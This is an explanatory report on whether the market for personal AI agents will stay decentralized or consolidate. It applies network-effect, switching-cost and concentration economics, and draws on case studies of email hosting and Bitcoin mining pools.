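# Will personal AI agents stay decentralized or consolidate around a few providers?

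## Personal AI agents and the forces that concentrate markets

A personal AI agent is an AI program that has standing access to one person's data and accounts and carries out tasks for them. In a typical task, a user might ask the agent on their phone to move a Thursday meeting with two colleagues because it clashes with a dentist appointment. The agent checks the calendar for attendees and free hours, skipping anything before ten because the user has complained about early meetings. It writes to both colleagues proposing Friday at eleven, and updates the calendar when they accept.

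People can self-host a personal AI agent, meaning they run it on a machine they own or control, or they can rent one from a company. A user's provider is whoever operates the service the user depends on. Both arrangements exist in 2026, and it is not yet clear whether the market will stay spread over many providers or consolidate around a few. The same question came up earlier with telephones, computers and banks, and the economic ideas that people now apply to agents come mostly from those markets.

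### The parts of an agent

Moving that meeting depended on several separate components. A language model read the request and worked out each next step. The agent software passed the request to the model, carried out the step the model picked, returned the result and repeated this until the job was finished. The user's dislike of early meetings came from stored memory. The calendar, mailbox and address book are other companies' services, which the agent reached through connections the user had authorised. The user reached the agent through a phone, whose maker may have some control over which agents can run on it and what they can read.

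Each of these can concentrate or disperse separately. A hobbyist might run free agent software and store its memory at home, but still send every request to a model run by a large company. The hobbyist could switch to an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, but their calendar would probably still be with another large company. Hundreds of small firms could also sell agents that all call the same model.

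The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from the French competition authority, describes a market with this kind of unevenness. Starting an agent business is easier than training a model, because a newcomer can build on someone else's model, but growing the business is harder. Established companies can put an agent into an operating system, browser or messaging service that people already use, while a newcomer has to pay to reach each user. An agent's main operating cost is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. The Autorité reports that inference costs much more than training, rises in proportion to use, and is more expensive for agents than for chatbots because an agent works through a task in successive stages.

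### Three meanings of "decentralized"

People may mean different things when they call a market decentralized. Some mean that many providers share it and none is very large. Others mean that users, rather than providers, control the software and data. A third group cares mainly about whether users can easily leave any provider, however many providers there are.

A market can pass one of these tests and fail another. Twenty agent companies of equal size would pass on numbers but fail on exit if each held years of its users' history in a form no rival could read. A market with one dominant company would fail on numbers, but it would pass on exit if customers could move everything elsewhere in an afternoon. If self-hosted agents all call one company's model, users control the software and memory, but that company has a monopoly on the model layer (the language model itself). Email has long been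 mixed in this way, since anyone may run a mail server but a few hosts carry most people's mail.

Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, also divide decentralization by resource: data that stays with the people and institutions that hold it, computation on many small devices, and coordination without a central organiser. They give personal agents as one reason to decentralize, since such agents need private data and a close knowledge of their users' preferences, and a few companies running billions of them would hold an enormous amount of both. This argument is about control, and it would apply almost as strongly to ten providers as to three, as long as the providers held the data.

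### What pulls users together and what holds them in place

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is worth more to someone whose friends also have one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave the idea much of its modern form. They modeled competition among several firms, whereas earlier formal work had mostly looked at a monopolist running a communications network. They also included indirect effects. A buyer of a personal computer gains nothing directly when a stranger buys the same kind, but more buyers attract more software. Agents would have a similar indirect effect if, for example, a restaurant chain built a booking connection for the most popular agent and not for the others.

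Two of Katz and Shapiro's results are important here. First, buyers have to guess how large each network will become, and the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes depending on those guesses. If people expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it then does dominate. Second, different firms' products belong to the same network if they work together. When all of them do, their model has only one possible outcome, in which firms with equal costs have equal shares.

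Scale economies look similar, but they work by lowering the cost per user as the provider grows. A security team that protects a service with one million users doesn't need to be ten times larger to protect ten million. Inference offers less of this saving than one might think if its cost rises in proportion to use. Savings are more likely in software, security and building connections to other services.

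A switching cost is what a user loses or must redo when changing provider, such as setting up standing payments again after moving to a new bank. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) brought together the research on switching costs and network effects in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a draft of a survey chapter that appeared in 2007. They argue that both come from a wish for compatibility, either with one's own earlier purchases (switching costs) or with other people's purchases (network effects). Switching costs can be surprisingly large even for ordinary products. One study in their survey estimated the average implicit cost of switching breakfast cereals at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands.

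Switching costs also change how firms price. In the simplest case, a seller's costs are c₁ now and c₂ later, and a customer who has signed up would lose s by leaving. The seller can then charge almost c₂ + s in the later period. Rivals know this, so they compete for the customer at the start and push the first price down to c₁ − s. The early discount offsets the later markup, so the customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, as they would without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer think the two seldom offset each other so exactly in real markets, and that switching costs probably raise prices on balance.

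Switching costs do not always favour the largest firm, though. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes a "fat-cat" effect. If a firm with many existing customers must charge old and new customers the same price, it earns more by keeping that price high than by lowering it to attract new ones. Smaller rivals can undercut it and win people who have not chosen yet, so large shares tend to shrink. Switching costs do obstruct an entrant that needs to win large numbers of other firms' existing customers. Their effect on concentration therefore depends partly on how much of the market consists of first-time users.

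A default is the option a user gets without choosing, such as the assistant that opens when someone holds down the button on a new phone. It works much like a switching cost for people who have never picked anything. Multi-homing means using several competing services at once, as people do when they keep one messaging app for relatives and another for colleagues. It weakens a network effect because nobody has to give up one group of contacts to reach another. It is less clear how easily people could multi-home with agents. Trying a second chatbot takes a minute, but two agents with authority over the same calendar could undo each other's work, and the user would have to teach both the same preferences, such as how to handle early meetings.

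Finally, a provider can learn from user data. An agent company that has seen a million people reschedule meetings can learn which proposals colleagues tend to accept. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning across users, which improves the service for everybody and behaves like a network effect, from learning within one user's history, which behaves like a switching cost. The Autorité de la concurrence sees both effects among agents. It says that large integrated companies have usage data that competitors cannot reasonably replicate, and that the histories agents keep make them more personal and harder to leave. It adds that lack of data is less of a barrier for specialised agents.

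Agents could also lower switching costs for other products. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that an agent can translate one service's data into another's format, and can click through a service's website if it offers no programming interface. A company would then gain little by keeping its systems closed. They concede that new lock-in could form around the agent frameworks. Someone might find it easy to change calendar, bank and music service because an agent handles the move, but very hard to change the agent.

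### How a small lead can become a monopoly

A small model shows how these forces combine. Two providers, A and B, charge the same price, and everyone uses exactly one of them. Each user has a position x between 0 and 1. Someone at 0 has tastes that suit A perfectly, someone at 1 has tastes that suit B, and users spread evenly along the line in between. Economists call this a Hotelling model. Three numbers describe the market:

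- t is the strength of taste: what a user at one end of the line would lose by using the provider at the other end.
- b is the strength of the network effect: what a user gains when everybody is on the same provider, compared with nobody.
- d is the quality gap, in A's favour.

If A has a share n of all users, then, leaving out whatever both providers offer equally, a user at position x gets

value from A = d − tx + bn

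value from B = −t(1 − x) + b(1 − n)

Some user finds the two values equal. Everyone to that user's left chooses A and everyone to the right chooses B, so the user's position is also A's share, and x = n. Putting n in place of x and solving gives

A's share = 1/2 + d / (2(t − b))

This holds while d is smaller than t − b. Once d reaches t − b, even the user whose tastes suit B best would rather be on A with everyone else, and the market tips. A market tips when it moves to one provider, or very few, because each gain in share brings further gains.

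If t = 1 and d = 0.1, A is slightly better, but tastes matter much more than the difference. With no network effect (b = 0), A gets 55% of users. It gets 56% with b = 0.2, 75% with b = 0.8, and all of them with b = 0.95, even though A is no better in any of these cases.

The jump comes from feedback. Better quality alone puts A five percentage points above half the market. Those extra users make A more attractive, which brings in more users, and so on, with each round b/t times the size of the one before. At b = 0.8, the rounds add up to five times the original gain, or 25 points. At b = 0.95, they would add up to twenty times the original gain, or 100 points, but A has the whole market after gaining 50.

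If b is larger than t + d, here 1.1, the better provider may end up with no users. Suppose b is 1.2. The formula then gives A a share of 25%, but this is now a tipping point rather than a stable outcome. Everyone ends up with A if people expect more than a quarter of users to choose it, and with B, the worse product, if they expect fewer. *Price competition in a differentiated products duopoly under network effects* (Griva and Vettas, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion in a fuller model where firms set their own prices. In that model, when prices do not influence expectations, one firm may capture the whole market, and it may be the low-quality one.

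Many models of this kind rule the possibility out by assuming that b is below t. *Two is enough* (2023), a paper on price competition with positive network effects, calls that a strong assumption for studying network effects, because it guarantees that taste outweighs them. The objection seems right, since the example above produces shared markets because t was set high enough.

Assuming equal prices is another simplification, though a less serious one. According to Farrell and Klemperer, research on firms that set prices over many periods is ambiguous. A leader that wants profit soon tends to raise its price and lose share, while a patient leader keeps its price low and extends its dominance. Economists also disagree about how well buyers coordinate. Optimists expect buyers to choose the better offer, helped by standards bodies, low introductory prices and communication. In that case, competition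 to win the whole market can be fiercer than ordinary competition. Pessimists expect buyers to choose whatever was popular before. Farrell and Klemperer lean towards the pessimists, and so favour policies that encourage compatibility.

### What interoperability and portability change

Horizontal interoperability lets competing services exchange messages or data with each other. If it is complete, a user of either provider can reach every user of both, so both providers offer the full network effect b. b then cancels out when users compare the two, and A's share becomes 1/2 + d/(2t). At b = 0.8, this brings A's share from 75% back to 55%. A still leads because of its higher quality, but having more users no longer adds to that lead.

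Partial interoperability also considerably weakens the network effect that separates the providers. If contact with a user of the other service is worth half as much as contact with a user of one's own, perhaps because the services exchange text but not video, that effect is only half of b.

| Network effect (b) | A's share, no interoperability | A's share, half | A's share, full |
|---|---|---|---|
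| 0.2 | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 58% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 60% | 55% |

The larger provider will resist compatibility because its users gain less from it. When A has 75% of users, opening the networks to each other gives A's users access to the other 25% and B's users access to the other 75%. At b = 0.8, that is worth 0.2 to each user of A and 0.6 to each user of B. Farrell and Klemperer call this the levelling effect. They point to the Bell telephone system, which declined to connect with independent companies in its early years of competition, and to AOL, which did not link its instant messaging to rivals' services. WordPerfect sought compatibility with WordStar while WordStar dominated word processing, but opposed compatibility once it had a challenger of its own. Small firms also act in their own interest, and Katz and Shapiro found that they may favour compatibility even where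 it makes society worse off overall.

The effect of letting services exchange messages depends on where the advantage of size comes from. Suppose the larger provider's product improves because it learns from more users, and this improvement enters the formula the same way b does. If the whole 0.8 came from learning and none from contact between users, letting the two services exchange messages would change nothing, and A would keep its 75%. The same is true of scale economies that make a larger provider cheaper. This matters for an agent that moves meetings by email, because colleagues receive an ordinary message and need not care which agent sent it. The direct network effect there may be close to zero. If so, measures that target it would have little effect, whatever they achieved for telephones.

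Two other remedies act on different terms. Vertical interoperability affects the quality gap by letting a rival's product use the functions of a platform it depends on, such as a phone's operating system. If A is otherwise better than the phone maker's own agent by 0.1, but cannot read the phone's messages, and reading them is worth 0.2, A is in practice worse by 0.1. Data portability affects switching costs by letting users take data from one provider to another in a usable form.

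Now suppose that everyone already uses B, A is an entrant, and switching has a cost s. With full interoperability, a user whose tastes favour neither will switch only if A's quality lead, d, is greater than s. At s = 0.1, the switching cost cancels out A's quality lead, and A wins only the half of users whose tastes already favour it. The switching cost would have to reach 1.1 to keep A out completely.

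Without interoperability, a much smaller switching cost is enough to keep A out. If users judge A by its empty starting network, the user with the most to gain from moving gains t + d − b, which is 0.3 at b = 0.8, so any switching cost of 0.3 or more leaves A with no users. Farrell and Klemperer similarly explain that switching costs discourage large-scale entry, which has to take users from the incumbent, while network effects discourage small-scale entry, which has to begin with a small network.

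### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It runs from near 0, for many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, whose HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when there are fewer firms and when their shares become less equal. In the two-provider model, a 55–45 split gives 5,050 and a 75–25 split gives 6,250.

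US authorities call a market moderately concentrated if the index is between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800. A market of equal firms needs at least six to stay below the upper line, since the index is 1,667 with six firms and 2,000 with five. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. A merger of firms with shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab, so a firm with 20% that buys one with 5% adds 200 points. The 1,800 line dates from 1982; the authorities raised it in 2010 and went back to it in 2023. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told its staff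 that the 2023 guidelines would stay in use until the agencies adopted a revision.

A company that grows without buying anyone can push the index past 1,800 without triggering a presumption under these rules. The index also measures only the first of the three meanings of "decentralized", the number and size of providers, and not who controls the data or how hard it is to leave. Its value also depends on how the market is defined. The Autorité de la concurrence puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in AI agents above 84%, which implies an index above 2,350 even if the three had equal shares. Counting the software that hobbyists run at home, or the models that this software calls, could give a very different number.

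## Email, an open standard with fewer and fewer hosts

Email has had full horizontal interoperability since the 1980s, meaning that a customer of any mail host can write to a customer of any other. A host should therefore get no network effect from being large. But over the past ten years, the owners of popular domains have moved steadily towards Google and Microsoft, and the share who run their own mail servers has roughly halved.

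### How a message finds its server

Suppose a baker writes to a flour mill at orders@mill.example.

1. The baker's mail program hands the message to the baker's mail server.
2. That server looks up mill.example in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names. The mill has published an MX ("mail exchanger") record there, which names the server that accepts its mail.
3. The baker's server connects to the mill's server and passes the message on, using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP).
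4. The mill's server keeps the message until someone at the mill reads it.

Nobody has to approve either server. The mill can run one in its office, rent one, or name a Google server in its MX record. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham's 2023 document for engineers who design internet protocols, uses email as an example of federation, in which many independently run servers form one network through a shared protocol.

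Different companies can also handle different stages of an email's delivery, as *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) describes. An MX record may name a filtering company that removes spam and forwards the rest to the mailbox's host. This makes it harder to tell which company hosts which mailboxes.

### Counting the hosts

In August 2026 the Internet Society published Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, which tracks these public records over ten years. It uses daily DNS snapshots of the million most popular domains, of which about 659,000 publish an MX record. Berezin identified providers by comparing the server name in each domain's preferred record with about 310 known patterns. The share of domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% on 18 July 2026. By then Google had 21.8% and Microsoft 16.8%, or 38.6% together. The next named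 provider, the filtering company Proofpoint, had 1.9%.

The figure for self-run servers is the least certain of these. *The state of email infrastructure*, an earlier post from the same project, put 24% of domains in a "generic" group with server names like mail.example.com. It said not all of these were self-hosted, because web-hosting companies assign such names by default. The 22.4% probably covers much the same group. A business also looks self-hosted if it uses a filtering company under its own server name.

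Other errors understate the leading providers' share. Berezin's method misses Microsoft customers whose MX records reach Microsoft through an alias. *Microsoft 365 Mail Adoption in Switzerland* (2026) found Microsoft in the MX records of 9.71% of Swiss domains. Adding a second test, which also picks up organisations with part of their mail elsewhere, raised the figure to 17.48%. The ten-year comparison is also weaker because its figures from before 2022 come from a different list of popular domains. The current list leans towards the United States and Europe.

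Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, had dealt with the naming problem by checking how each server identifies itself when another machine connects. They used the server's security certificate first, then its greeting, and the MX name only if both failed. In samples they had labelled by hand, this method was right at least 97% of the time. MX names alone were right for only 40% of a sample of .com domains, each with a unique MX record.

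Among 93,538 domains that stayed in the top million from June 2017 to June 2021, Google's share of email hosting rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%, while self-hosting fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. More than a quarter of the domains that stopped self-hosting moved to Google or Microsoft.

The leaders' combined share in 2021 was therefore 39.3%, slightly above Berezin's figure for 2026. This doesn't mean consolidation stopped, because Liu and colleagues studied only long-lived popular domains and could identify providers despite misleading names. Jukka Ruohonen's *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) offers a closer comparison. It found that about 24% of popular domains had at least one MX record at Google or Microsoft. Berezin's 38.6% is well above that, even though he counted only preferred records. Email hosting therefore seems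 to be consolidating, and genuine self-hosting is probably well below 22.4%.

Smaller providers have a larger share in counts that include less popular domains. In *State of Email DNS 2026*, Rob (2026) counted 30.3 million domains with working MX records, and more than half of them used a provider outside the top 20. The results of W3Techs' website survey, *Market shares of email server providers*, fall between Rob's and Berezin's.

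| Count | What it covers | Google | Microsoft | Points the two add to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin, July 2026 | 659,000 popular domains | 21.8% | 16.8% | about 760 |
| W3Techs, March 2026 | websites, from a wider list | 17.0% | 13.5% | about 470 |
| Rob, May 2026 | 30.3 million domains | 11.97% | 9.60% | about 240 |

An older count, Jan Schaumann's *Who reads your email?* (2023), published by the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, looked up 203 million domains and gave Google about 34%. That is higher than Rob's result, probably because it counts the same domains several times, as Google's customers usually list several of its servers. Google's main server appeared in the records of 9.6 million domains, about 12% of the 81 million that had an MX record, which is close to Rob's result.

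The last column of the table squares the two shares, as the HHI does. No other provider named in Berezin's data has more than 1.9%. If no unnamed provider does either, the remaining 61.4% of domains can add at most about 120 points, which would keep the total below 900, too low to count as even moderately concentrated. By this measure, domain owners still have plenty of hosts to choose from. The earlier post from Berezin's project concluded from a combined share of 37.94% that the two companies were not dominant, whereas the August article presented 38.6% as heavy consolidation.

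Both descriptions are about domains, but most people care about mailboxes. A plumber's website with one email address counts as one domain, and so does gmail.com, although Gmail had an estimated 1.5 billion users in 2021, according to UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?*, a summary of the study by Liu and colleagues. Small businesses often get their email and website from the same local hosting company, so these companies host many domains with few mailboxes each. The domain figures can't rule out the possibility that one host has 40% of all mailboxes, which alone would add 1,600 points to a mailbox HHI.

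### Spam and the disadvantages of a small server

Spam costs very little to send, but Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Every mail host therefore has to filter spam, and large hosts have an advantage. When a new spam campaign starts, a host with hundreds of millions of mailboxes soon receives enough complaints to recognise it, while a server with six mailboxes may receive none. Rao and Reiley say that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email among a few providers.

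Interoperability does not remove this advantage, but a small host can get some of it by paying a filtering company such as Proofpoint or Mimecast. These companies receive a customer's mail, remove the spam and forward the rest to the customer's own server. Liu and colleagues found that these services were growing too.

Small servers have a harder time getting their own mail accepted. SMTP defines how to deliver a message, but the receiving host decides whether to put it in the inbox or the spam folder, or refuse it. Large hosts base much of this decision on the sender's reputation, meaning the track record of its domain and IP address. In 2024, Google's *Set up your Postmaster Tools account* described four grades of reputation, from "high" senders, whose mail Gmail would rarely mark as spam, to "bad" senders, whose mail it would almost always reject or mark as spam.

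A household server sends too little mail to build much of a reputation, and its owner may not be able to see that reputation at all. Google showed reputation data only for senders with a sizeable daily volume, which Microsoft puts at roughly 100 messages a day to different Gmail users. An owner who shares an IP address with other senders can also suffer for what they do. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that the activity of any sender on a shared address affects the reputation of all.

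Mail hosts also check that senders are who they say they are, using three standards:

- SPF is a DNS record that lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, so that the receiver can confirm that the domain's owner sent it.
- DMARC requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the visible "From" address, and tells receivers what to do with messages that fail.

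On 1 February 2024, Google made some of this compulsory for mail to personal Gmail accounts. All senders need SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection and matching DNS entries for their server, and must keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day needs all three standards, plus one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches this volume even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, and Gmail began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025.

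The 2024 rules are unlikely to be a main cause of the decline in self-hosting, which began years earlier. They are fairly easy for a household to meet, and even large senders can treat some of them as a formality. Berezin counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing messages. The most common record, used by 58,064 domains, set a policy of no action. Meeting the three standards is also weak evidence that anyone wants the mail, since a spammer can set them up for a new domain.

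Google's rules for senders show how much influence comes from mailboxes rather than domains. The rules cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, which barely affect the domain counts because nearly all of them share gmail.com. Google's 21.8% share of domains comes from businesses that host their own domains with it, and mail to those businesses is exempt. Google also offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements, so a household whose mail goes missing does not appear to qualify.

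Nottingham describes the same imbalance more generally. Anti-spam measures have made a mail server much more work to run, which encourages people to hand the job to a specialist. When a large host refuses a small server's mail, the small server's operator can't reach many people and has little recourse. In the model's terms, customers of small hosts then have only partial interoperability, and some of the network effect returns.

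### One person's server

Fenollosa (2022) started running a mail server at home in 1999, as he recounts in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*. Many other servers blocked whole ranges of home internet addresses, so he moved his server to a rented machine. He set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, joined the monitoring programmes that Google and Microsoft offer to senders, and got full marks from an online configuration test. He says he had used the same IP address for ten years without sending any spam. Large hosts still discarded his messages, sometimes without notice, and he blamed public and private blocklists. In September 2022 he changed his domain's MX records to point to a large provider.

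Fenollosa accused the large companies of doing this deliberately to stifle competition, although he partly withdrew the charge in a footnote. He proposed modest remedies. A first ban would last ten minutes and each later one longer, blocklists would no longer cover whole ranges of addresses, and legitimate servers could appeal, for a fee if necessary. Hosts could adopt all of this without changing SMTP. A regulator that wanted to protect small hosts would likewise have to address how large hosts treat incoming mail, because the protocol is already open.

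One person's experience can't show how common the problem is. *Self-hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest* (2022), a reply published the same day, accepted many of Fenollosa's complaints but urged people to keep running their own servers. Four years later, Sean Kamath, who runs two small servers for family members, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article that Google usually marked their mail as spam and Hotmail said the servers were on a blocklist.

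### Email as part of an office package

Spam explains why people stop running servers better than it explains why they choose Google or Microsoft. Web-hosting companies also have specialists and many customers, so they could take over the work just as well. But among 580,537 .com domains that Liu and colleagues followed, the shares of the hosting companies GoDaddy and United Internet fell between 2017 and 2021, while those of Google and Microsoft rose.

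Bundling is a likely reason. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 combine email with documents, calendars and file storage. A firm that already pays for the package gets mailboxes with it, so using a separate mail host means an extra bill and some extra work. GoDaddy now resells Microsoft 365, as Rob notes, and counting those domains would raise Microsoft's share in his data from 9.6% to more than 14%. None of these studies measures how much of the movement comes from bundling and how much from spam. If bundling matters a lot, making it easier for small servers to deliver mail would bring back fewer of them than Fenollosa might hope.

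### Keeping an address when changing hosts

Fenollosa gave up his server but kept his address. He owned the domain, so he only had to change where its MX records pointed. People who wrote to him didn't need to do anything, and he could move again if he disliked the new host. Changing the records doesn't move old messages, so someone has to copy them to the new host.

Large customers switch providers too. Google's share of US government (.gov) domains stopped rising between December 2019 and June 2021, and Liu and colleagues found that most of the domains that left had moved to Microsoft. Easy switching probably also sped up consolidation, because someone tired of running a server could move to Google and still exchange email with all the same people. In the model, easy switching helps whichever provider offers the better service, which may be the largest one.

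The owner of a gmail.com address can't move in the same way. Google controls the domain and its MX records, so a user who leaves can take copies of old messages but has to give up the address. They then have to tell their contacts and change their login at every shop, bank and club where they used it. Forwarding makes this easier, but only while they keep the Google account open.

Owning a domain avoids this, though it costs a yearly fee and takes some work to set up. It is most useful to someone who buys it early, before hundreds of people and companies have the old address. If a personal AI agent arranged meetings by email from an address at the user's own domain, the user could replace both the agent and the mail host, and colleagues could keep using the same address.

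## Bitcoin mining and the growth of mining pools

Large mail hosts are better at recognising spam and getting their own messages delivered, but Bitcoin's rules give large miners no advantage of this kind. A miner with a thousandth of the network's computing power can expect a thousandth of the rewards, and combining with others in a mining pool doesn't raise that average. Almost all miners have joined pools anyway, and in early October 2026 five pools produced about 81% of new blocks.

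### What miners do

Bitcoin records payments without a bank or other central record-keeper. Miners, who may be individuals or companies, run machines that compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, to the public record. A machine combines a guessed number with the block's contents, runs both through a scrambling function (a hash), and wins if the result starts with enough zeros. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the network's guesses per second, or hash rate. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes. A win was worth about $270,000 in early October 2026, at the prices in Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*.

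Bitcoin relies on competition among miners instead of trust in a record-keeper. Miners get paid only if later miners build on their blocks, which gives them a reason to record payments honestly. The design therefore assumes many independent miners. Anyone with more than half the hash rate could outpace everyone else and rewrite recent payments or exclude new ones. Even a pool with 40% has about a 50% chance of outpacing the others for six blocks, according to *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), an analysis by the pseudonymous Bitcoin developer b10c.

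### Why miners joined pools

The network finds about 52,560 blocks a year. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the hash rate, perhaps a few dozen modern machines, can expect to find 0.53 of them, worth about $142,000. Each guess is independent, so the number of blocks the miner finds follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding none is e^(−0.5256), or 59%, in one year and 7% in five years, and the miner must pay for electricity every month in the meantime.

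A mining pool combines its members' hash rate and shares the rewards. A pool with 30% of the network finds about 43 blocks a day. The same miner would supply 1/30,000 of the pool's hash rate and receive about $9 per block, or $390 a day. That adds up to the same $142,000 a year, before the pool's fee.

The operator divides the money according to how many near misses each member finds, which are results with somewhat fewer zeros than a winning one needs. Machines find these often enough that the count accurately measures how much work each member has done.

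Cong, He and Li (2019), in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, estimated how much a steadier income was worth to a Bitcoin miner in early 2018. They considered a miner with one machine, $100,000 of wealth and an ordinary dislike of risk. The machine earned $9.26 a day on average, but the miner would have valued the income from mining alone the same as a guaranteed $4.00 a day. Pooling with one identical machine would have raised that value to about $5.85, and joining a large pool would have raised it to almost $9.26. Pools had 5% of Bitcoin's hash rate in June 2011 and almost all of it by late 2015.

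Steadier income explains why solo mining nearly disappeared, but it doesn't explain as well why some pools became so large. The table shows how much income typically varies because of luck over 30 days, as one standard deviation relative to the average.

| Share of hash rate | Blocks expected in 30 days | Typical swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (the miner alone) | 0.04 | 480% |
| 1% | 43 | 15% |
| 5% | 216 | 7% |
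| 30% | 1,296 | 3% |

Even a pool with 1% removes most of the risk, and many miners could probably live with the difference between 7% and 3%.

Size matters more to the operator if the pool uses a pay-per-share contract. The operator then pays members a fixed amount for each near miss, whether or not the pool finds any blocks, and bears all the risk from luck. A pool with 1% of the hash rate would face monthly swings of 15%, while the average pool fee in 2018 was 1.3%. *Blockchain mining in pools* (2021) derives the probability that such an operator is ruined. Small operators need larger reserves relative to their business, which gives large pools an advantage that does not come from Bitcoin's own rules. Every pool whose payment method Hashrate Index listed in October 2026 used pay-per-share or a variant of it.

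Several groups tried to build decentralized pools, which let miners share rewards without an operator, but the last Bitcoin block from one dates from 2019, according to *Securing Consensus from Long-Range Attacks through Collaboration* (2023). The paper attributes this to members who didn't do their assigned tasks and a lack of accountability. These pools also require every member to run a full node, a program that checks all Bitcoin payments. *StrongChain* (2019) argues that miners preferred ordinary pools because they were easy to set up and join. It proposes different mining rules under which a much smaller pool could pay out as steadily as a large one, but these rules wouldn't address convenience.

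### Pool operators and machine owners

| Pool | Mid-May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| Top five together | 78.1% | 80.9% |

Hashrate Index estimates these shares from about a week of blocks, so luck can easily move Foundry's figure by one or two percentage points. The October shares give an HHI of about 1,620, which is in the range US authorities call moderately concentrated.

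The true figure may be higher. Before machines start guessing, someone has to draft the block by choosing which payments go into it. This draft is called a block template. b10c reports that several smaller pools send out templates very similar to AntPool's, and considers it likely but unproven that they are relaying AntPool's work under their own names. A small operator might do this so that AntPool bears the risk of bad luck. If all the pools on b10c's April 2025 list were still relaying AntPool's work in October 2026, AntPool's group had about 32% of the hash rate and the HHI was about 2,150, well above the line for a highly concentrated market.

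A pool's share doesn't show who owns the machines. Foundry's 26.6% belongs mostly to members who can switch pools, whereas MARA Pool, with 3.8%, is private. Ownership is also concentrated. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2019) traced payments from the three largest pools of its time and found that fewer than 18 members of each received over half of the identified payouts. These payouts are only a rough guide to ownership because some large members may have been acting for others, and the data is several years old.

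As with email, easy switching doesn't prevent consolidation among mining pools. Members can leave a pool by changing a setting on their machines. Binance Pool's hash rate fell by about 65% between December 2025 and October 2026, according to 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026), a Chinese news report published the day before the pool was due to close. According to the report, some of the remaining members will probably move to Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool, increasing those pools' shares.

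### Chips, electricity and hosting

Owning mining machines does have economies of scale. Hashrate Index put mining income in early October at $40.88 a day for each petahash per second (a thousand trillion guesses a second). Machines that draw 20 kilowatts to reach that rate use 480 kilowatt-hours a day. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $38.40, which leaves the owner $2.48 for everything else. At five cents, the owner has $16.88 left. A company that can build next to a cheap power source or negotiate a bulk contract may therefore make several times as much from the same machine. Newer chips also increase what the owner keeps, because they use less electricity per guess.

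Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment keeps the number of blocks the same when efficient miners add machines, so everyone else earns less. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes a downturn that keeps pushing marginal machines offline while mining capital moves into AI.

These savings would concentrate machine ownership even if pools didn't exist, but they also help particular pools. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* attributes Foundry's position partly to its close ties to North American miners and hosting companies, which house other people's machines. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining chips, owns AntPool, and many of its partners use AntPool by default. A miner may therefore choose a pool along with a machine or a place to run it, much as a business gets an email host along with its office software.

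### Do large pools grow more slowly?

Cong and colleagues argue that pools need not become ever more concentrated, first because miners can split their machines between pools. A miner who divides them evenly between three pools, each with 10% of the hash rate, earns as steady an income as a miner in one pool with 30%. If everyone moved freely between pools, competition would push fees to zero and pool size wouldn't matter.

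In practice, some members stay in their pool out of inattention, loyalty or business ties. Cong and colleagues call these members' hash rate passive, and show that it lets pools charge fees. A lower fee attracts new machines, but those machines raise the mining difficulty, which reduces what all existing machines earn. A large pool has more existing machines, so it loses more from the added difficulty and chooses a higher fee. It then attracts fewer new members relative to its size and grows more slowly.

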